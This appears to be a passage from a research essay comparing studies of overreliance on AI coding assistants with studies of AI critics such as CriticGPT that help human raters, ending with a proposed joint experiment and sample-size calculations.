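GPT-4's answer in the CriticGPT paper removes any ".." from the path, then checks the start of the path with Python's startswith(). CriticGPT correctly flagged that symlinks and similarly named directories could defeat this check. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading and for error messages that might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated how serious these other issues were.

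CriticGPT's suggested repair is also incomplete. It recommends os.path.commonpath() "or a more robust method". This function compares whole directory names, so it would keep out "/safedir2", but it does not follow symlinks. Perry and colleagues would rate code with only that change as partially secure at best.

The example shows that a critic can find this flaw, but not how often, because the researchers chose the example as an illustration. Nobody recorded what grade a rater would have given the program without the critique, or whether reading the critique would have changed that grade. The coding experiment recorded what people handed in, but not whether a reviewer would have stopped it.

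CriticGPT also reviewed encryption programs by two of Perry and colleagues' participants, and made two specific comments on each. It caught the real flaw in the program that discards its authentication tag, but its complaint about the library's name was probably a hallucinated bug. That program closely resembles an answer that one participant got from Codex, so the code that the CriticGPT paper labels "human" may have come from an AI.

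The other program uses Fernet, a ready-made method that encrypts and authenticates a message. CriticGPT commented that the code does not handle non-text input and that it returns the decrypted message as bytes instead of text. The comment about bytes is a fair point about correctness, but neither comment identifies a security flaw. Both critiques end with a statement that the issues need fixing. A rater who went by the number of comments or their tone would grade the two programs about equally, although only the one without Fernet leaves messages open to tampering.

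### Conditions for comparing sizes

To say that programmers overrely on assistants more than raters overrely on critics, or by how much, researchers need results that meet five conditions.

Results can be compared only if they use the same unit. The 5% and 73% above cannot be subtracted from each other, because one is a share of outputs copied and the other is a share of people who made a mistake.

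They also need the same kind of ground truth. Expert coders count every security mistake they recognise, whereas bug inclusion scores only whether a reviewer found the planted bug. If the planted bug in a "/safedir" program were the confusion with "/safedir2", a reviewer who found it but missed the symlink problem would get the full score for bug inclusion, although expert coders would still find the program's security incomplete.

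To calculate added error, researchers must separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, and they need results from people who did the same cases without that AI's help.

Lastly, each case needs a final verdict, or a finished program that serves the same purpose. Even research on working developers often lacks this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how reviewers of AI-written pull requests turn their concerns into decisions.

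| Experiment | Unit | Ground truth | Results split by whether the AI was right | Comparison group without the help | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Program | Expert coding | No | Yes | The program handed in |
| McAleese and colleagues, bug finding | Critique | Known bugs | No | Yes | No |
| McAleese and colleagues, competition problems | Pair of programs | Test suites | No | Yes | Choice of program |
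| Tufano and colleagues | Review | Planted issues | No | Yes | No |

None of the published results from these experiments include the split needed to calculate added error. It is reasonable to ask for this split, since Jain and colleagues published it for fact-checking.

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, attribute much of the disagreement about the security of AI-written code to inconsistent methods. They built software for comparing people, models, and people working with models. It gives all three groups the same tasks and instructions, runs all the code in the same environment, and checks a program's security only if the program passes functional tests.

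Identical tasks and environments would help here too, but leaving out programs that fail the functional tests can distort a comparison between people with and without an assistant. In the "/safedir" task, 15 people with the assistant and 5 without it wrote functions that opened permitted files. Of these functions, 2 of the 15 written with the assistant (13%) were secure, compared with 3 of the 5 written without it (60%). Counting only these functions would widen the gap between the groups from 17 to 47 percentage points and leave only 20 people in the comparison.

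Comparing security only among participants whose code worked would undo part of the random assignment. If an assistant helps weaker programmers get their code to run, more of them will be included in the comparison, and their code may be less secure for reasons unrelated to the assistant's advice. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the share of secure programs among all participants.

### Worse code and better reviews

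A reader could summarise the two best-known papers by saying that AI assistants make code worse and AI critics make reviews better. Both can be true, because a model may write flawed code and still recognise the flaw when asked to look for it. In the "/safedir" example, GPT-4 wrote the faulty check, and CriticGPT, a model of the same family, found it.

Perry and colleagues compared finished programs, while McAleese and colleagues compared lists of faults. Their results would conflict only if they implied opposite predictions about the same outcome, such as whether the final program is secure. Neither team tested what happens when someone writes code with an assistant and then gets help from a critic.

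Both halves of the summary are also too general. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to write a small web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers gave each application one point for each of five protections it included, such as storing passwords safely.

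Among the 138 people whose programs worked, the average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not significant after the researchers adjusted for experience and other factors, although the difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065). If anything, the results lean towards more secure code with the assistant. But even the best group's programs had fewer than half of the protections on average. The scores also have the selection problem described above, since the number of working programs ranged from 41 of 53 with free Gemini to 50 of 53 with paid Gemini.

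These developers used a much newer model than Codex, had up to two days to submit their work, and were told to pay attention to security. Any of these could explain why the result differs from Perry and colleagues'. The claim that assistants make code less secure therefore applies to particular models and tasks.

The evidence that critics improve reviews is also mixed. CriticGPT helped contractors write more comprehensive critiques, but Tufano and colleagues found that ChatGPT's reviews did not help developers find more of the planted issues. In the one CriticGPT experiment where contractors had to choose the correct program, critiques made no significant difference.

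### A 5% copying rate and an 89% keeping rate

Participants copied about 5% of the assistant's outputs in the "/safedir" task, while reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' study kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. These figures don't show that reviewers rely on AI far more than programmers do.

The share of AI output that people use does not by itself measure overreliance. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for the same function 20 times, rewording the request until the code looks right, and then submits the last version unchanged. The copying rate is only 5%, even though the AI wrote all the submitted code. If a reviewer receives nine AI comments, checks each one carefully and keeps the eight that are correct, the keeping rate is 89% without any overreliance.

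Rates vary almost as much within research on coding assistants. In Jost and colleagues' study, the developers who used Gemini estimated that they had adopted about 57% of its suggestions. That is more than eleven times the copying rate for "/safedir", but it relies on their memory and probably includes suggestions they adapted. Even within Perry and colleagues' experiment, the rate ranged from zero in the C task to about 25% in the database task for people without security experience. Because rates differ this much between studies of similar tools, there is little reason to attribute the gap between 5% and 89% to the difference between writing and reviewing.

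### Errors that people let through

Studies of both kinds provide some evidence that an AI's mistakes end up in people's work. Participants with Codex mishandled symlinks more often than those without it. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers. Those who used a deliberately poisoned coding tool were more likely to write insecure code. In the critic experiments, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments reported more hallucinated bugs than contractors who worked alone.

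The effects are therefore in the same direction, and because they are measured against people without AI help, they do not merely reflect mistakes that everyone makes. Their sizes cannot be compared, because the errors have different consequences. A symlink flaw in a finished program is a security hole, while a hallucinated bug in a critique may not change the rater's verdict. For example, a rater can leave in the false complaint about the library's name and still grade the encryption program correctly because of its missing tag.

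The experiments also don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Perry and colleagues picked tasks that invite common security mistakes, and McAleese and colleagues' contractors planted bugs that a critic sometimes missed. A poisoned tool is an even more extreme case. These choices make sense if the aim is to observe failures at all, but the failure rate depends on how the researchers picked the tasks.

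The CriticGPT paper's re-rating of "flawless" answers comes closest to recording changed grades, but it has no independent ground truth, so it cannot show how many of the critic's errors raters accepted.

### Where people look

AI output may also lead people to search less widely. Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments covered 371 different lines of code between them, compared with 484 for those who started without any comments. Perry and colleagues suggest that programmers with the assistant may also have been less likely to search the web, where others learned how to check a path securely.

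This is a reasonable hypothesis for both activities, but only the study of reviewers has numbers, which cover the lines people commented on, not the lines they read. Perry and colleagues have screen recordings of every session, so someone could count how often each group consulted documentation or searched for security advice, but the published analysis does not include that count.

ChatGPT's comments seem to have drawn reviewers to new places as well as away from others, so "narrows" may not be quite the right word, either. Of the 371 lines that reviewers with ChatGPT's comments covered, 181 received no comments from anyone in the other two conditions, though some of the comments on these lines may have been trivial. Tufano and colleagues also cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which showing reviewers existing comments helped them find certain types of bugs they would otherwise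 have overlooked.

Attention can also shift in time. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional software engineers and interviewed them about security. It reports that engineers who used AI assistants seemed to think about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. They may lose nothing if this review is thorough. But a study that stops when the code is written would miss their later checks, and a study of reviewers alone would miss the protections they no longer thought of while writing.

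To test the hypothesis in both settings, researchers could plant one flaw that the AI's output draws attention to and another that it does not mention. If people using the AI find the unmentioned flaw less often than people working without the AI, the AI has probably drawn their attention away from it. If they find both flaws more often, the AI has helped them look more widely.

### How confident people are

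The evidence on confidence looks easier to compare, because both kinds of study asked people to rate themselves on a scale. In Perry and colleagues' study, participants with the assistant rated their code as more secure, on average, on every task. In Tufano and colleagues' study, reviewers rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 with ChatGPT's review and 3.5 without it. That difference was not significant, and the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher with the review.

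The questions were different, though. The programmers rated how much they agreed that they had solved a task securely, while the reviewers rated their confidence in a whole review. A programmer can also run the program and watch it work, which may raise confidence even if the run doesn't test security. A reviewer has no equivalent sign that the review is complete. This might explain the different results, but no experiment has tested it.

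Whether higher confidence is inflated depends on how well people did. In the encryption task, people with the assistant were more confident although their code was less secure, which suggests their confidence was inflated. Reviewers with ChatGPT's comments found the same median share of planted issues as those without and were about equally confident. Reviewers who received the complete list of planted issues reported nearly all of them, yet their confidence averaged only 3.8, so if anything they were underconfident.

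Trust in the assistant differs from confidence in one's own work. On the "/safedir" task, people with secure answers rated their trust in the AI to write secure code at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for people with insecure answers. This is weak evidence because only four people with the assistant had a secure answer, and people who knew about symlinks had good reason to trust it less. Conversely, one developer in the study by Jost and colleagues said they trusted Gemini because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether its code was insecure.

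Much like Perry and colleagues, Mousavi and colleagues asked developers whether they thought they had solved each task securely. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. This is overconfidence, but it is an effect of Copilot only if it is more common with Copilot than without it.

### Do the two fields need the same measures?

One could object that there is no reason to make these studies comparable. A company buys a coding assistant to get working software sooner, while a developer of AI models uses a critic to get better ratings and, through them, a better model. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test of a critic would compare models trained with and without its help, and counting bugs in finished software would not replace that test.

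The harm from errors differs too. An attacker may need only one symlink flaw in a released program. One wrong rating among many thousands may barely affect a trained model, though a small bias shared by many ratings could do real damage. A 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate could therefore be disastrous in one setting and tolerable in the other.

This is a good argument for separate measures of success, but not for two definitions of overreliance. What a company will do with the result doesn't affect whether someone followed an AI where it was wrong. Researchers can report added error in the same form for programmers and raters, then weight it differently for each group. Studies of raters would also need to report whether the errors share a pattern, since an average cannot show that.

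The two jobs are also becoming harder to separate. Perry and colleagues noticed that assistants shift work from writing code to testing it, and quoted a participant who said "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". The engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* increasingly thought about security as reviewers of code that an AI had written. A manager of such a team needs to know whether the same person is more likely to miss a flaw as the author or as the reviewer, but can't learn this from results in different units.

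### A joint experiment

Researchers could compare overreliance on coding assistants with overreliance on critics by using the same tasks for both. They would randomly assign people to be authors, who write a program, or reviewers, who decide whether a program is fit to use. Within each role, only some people would get AI help. Reviewers without help would see the same model-written programs as reviewers with help, but without a critic's comments.

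The researchers would prepare the AI's output in advance, so that everyone with help on a given task sees the same thing. For "/safedir" it could look like this:

| The AI's output is | Author receives | Reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A function that finds the file's real location and compares whole directory names | A comment that identifies the symlink flaw in a faulty function |
| Wrong | A function that relies on startswith(), with a statement that it is secure | A comment that reports a hallucinated bug in a sound function |
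| Silent | A function that opens the file, with no directory check and no warning | A report of no problems in a faulty function |

Reviewers should also see programs without bugs for which the critic reports no problems. Otherwise they could learn to expect a bug whenever the critic reports no problems.

The researchers would use a hidden test suite to judge both authors and reviewers. For this task, the tests would open a permitted file, then try to escape the permitted directory using "..", a symlink and the directory "/safedir2". A program would count as sound only if it passed every test, so replacing startswith() with os.path.commonpath() without handling symlinks would not be enough. An author would make an error by submitting a program that failed the tests, and a reviewer by passing a faulty program or rejecting a sound one. Each person would then have one right or wrong result per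 task, and the researchers could calculate added error separately for right, wrong and silent output.

The roles would still differ, because an author with wrong advice has to write something better, while a reviewer only has to reject the program or ignore the comment. Authors could therefore make more errors because their job is harder. Comparing them with authors who work without AI corrects for this, but added error can still reach higher values in whichever role people find easier without AI, so researchers should report the unaided error rates next to it. Participants also can't ask follow-up questions about prepared output, so the results would apply less directly to long conversations with an assistant or agent.

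The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those so far. For two groups of equal size, with error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, a common approximation of the number of judgements needed in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 45% of people make an error without help and 55% with it, the calculation is:

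**n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 390**

Jost and colleagues used the same two thresholds to plan their study, but they needed only 53 people per group because they were looking for a larger effect. With a yes-or-no result near 50%, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 26 percentage points. With Perry and colleagues' groups of 33 and 14, the difference would have to be about 40 points for the same chance of detection. An experiment of either size could easily miss a 10-point effect, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there is no effect.

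The 390 judgements must also be independent, and several judgements from one person are not. Suppose each participant does six tasks, two for each kind of AI output, so that only two count towards added error where the AI is wrong. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the researchers need about 430 such judgements instead of 390, or about 215 people in each group.

They would have to recruit more than that, because some people will not follow the rules. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of 189 participants, including seven who used AI despite being in the group without it. They had also decided not to tell recruits that the study was about AI, after someone in a pilot quit on learning they would have to work without it. Mousavi and colleagues invited 143 developers and got usable data from 44.

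The researchers would need about twice as many judgements per group to test whether added error differs by 10 points between authors and reviewers, because they would be comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. That is about 780 judgements in each of four groups, or roughly 1,700 people in total under the same assumptions. At the $60 that Jost and colleagues paid each developer, the fees alone would be about $100,000. A cheaper first experiment could test for a 20-point difference between people with and without help in a single role, which would take only about 95 independent judgements per group.
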